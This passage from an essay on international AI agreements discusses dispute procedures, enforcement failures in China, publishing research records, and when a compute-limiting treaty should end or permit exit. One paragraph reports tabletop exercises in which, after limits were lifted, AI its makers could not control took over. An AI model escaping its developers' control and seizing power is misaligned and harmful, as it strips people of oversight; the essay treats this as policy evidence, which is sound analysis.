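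1a3orn's example of a better system is the World Trade Organization, which has rules for settling disputes. But its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments to it. A procedure cannot force a great power to accept a result, but it could still settle smaller disputes and slow down larger ones, for instance by pausing a disputed project for 60 days while a joint panel examined it. That would give both governments a way to back down before anyone threatened a data centre.

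The 80,000 Hours interview suggests one way such a deal could end. The project has run about ten tabletop exercises whose players start out wanting a deal like Plan A. On average, these went much better than its other exercises. But in roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without making research open, and learned little about safety. A new administration then lifted the limits, and AI that its makers could not control took over. About ten games among people interested in AI safety are weak evidence, but changes of government have ended real agreements, including the one with Iran.

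### Enforcement inside China

An agreement could also fail in China without the country's leaders deciding to cheat. Chinese regulators are not independent of the government, and local officials often enforce the rules even though they gain from growth and prestige. An official whose city hosts a famous AI company would have good reason to warn the company about an inspection.

After Beijing launched a national clean-up of air pollution in 2013, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspection teams.

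Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. But emissions rose again after 2012, and in 2019 scientists using measurements from South Korea and Japan traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China, mainly to two provinces. China closed illegal factories, and emissions fell quickly. The case is encouraging because outsiders detected the breach without inspectors and China corrected it. But this took years, and a secret AI training run would not emit a gas that other countries could measure.

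China can enforce a rule well when its leaders care about it. Its nuclear power industry has a good safety record and accepts some international inspections. The Communist Party also has committees inside technology companies that could report violations. An agreement should therefore hold China's central government responsible for local failures rather than depend on an independent regulator, which China is unlikely to create.

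Plan A proposes publishing the records of frontier research as it happens. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that visiting auditors could miss things or be fooled, whereas rival companies and foreign governments would have a strong incentive to look for violations. Publication would make it harder for local officials to protect a company, as long as the records were genuine, but it would not cover undeclared data centres.

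### When an agreement should end

Governments that agree to limit AI also have to decide when to lift the limits. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that defined what would count as solving the problem. Most specified how long they would last or how a member could leave.

Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a cap on training compute. A fixed date is easy to check but is unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted the limits to stay could stage an accident, and a safe record under the limits would not show that AI was safe without them. Progress in safety research is the most accurate test, but experts disagree about what would be enough. Scher and colleagues suggest a combination that includes years of success in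 solving alignment problems (making AI act as people intend) and a single, internationally monitored development project.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the members had not agreed on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This allows governments to act before they know exactly what safety requires. However, a government that wanted to resume racing would only have to reject every proposal and refuse an extension. Five years is also much longer than the 19 months for which Gan's main example holds, so the members would probably have to limit the growth in chips as well.

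Under Finke's plan, a country could also leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. This exit clause is mainly meant to protect members from an outsider that is catching up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that saw an outsider start building could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the clause.

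Four months is a third of the notice in MIRI's draft, and the departing country would keep its chips. Governments would find such terms easier to accept, but the remaining members would have less time to respond. A country could prepare secretly before giving notice, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961. If the other members needed six months to restart their programmes, that country could restart its own two months earlier without breaking the agreement.
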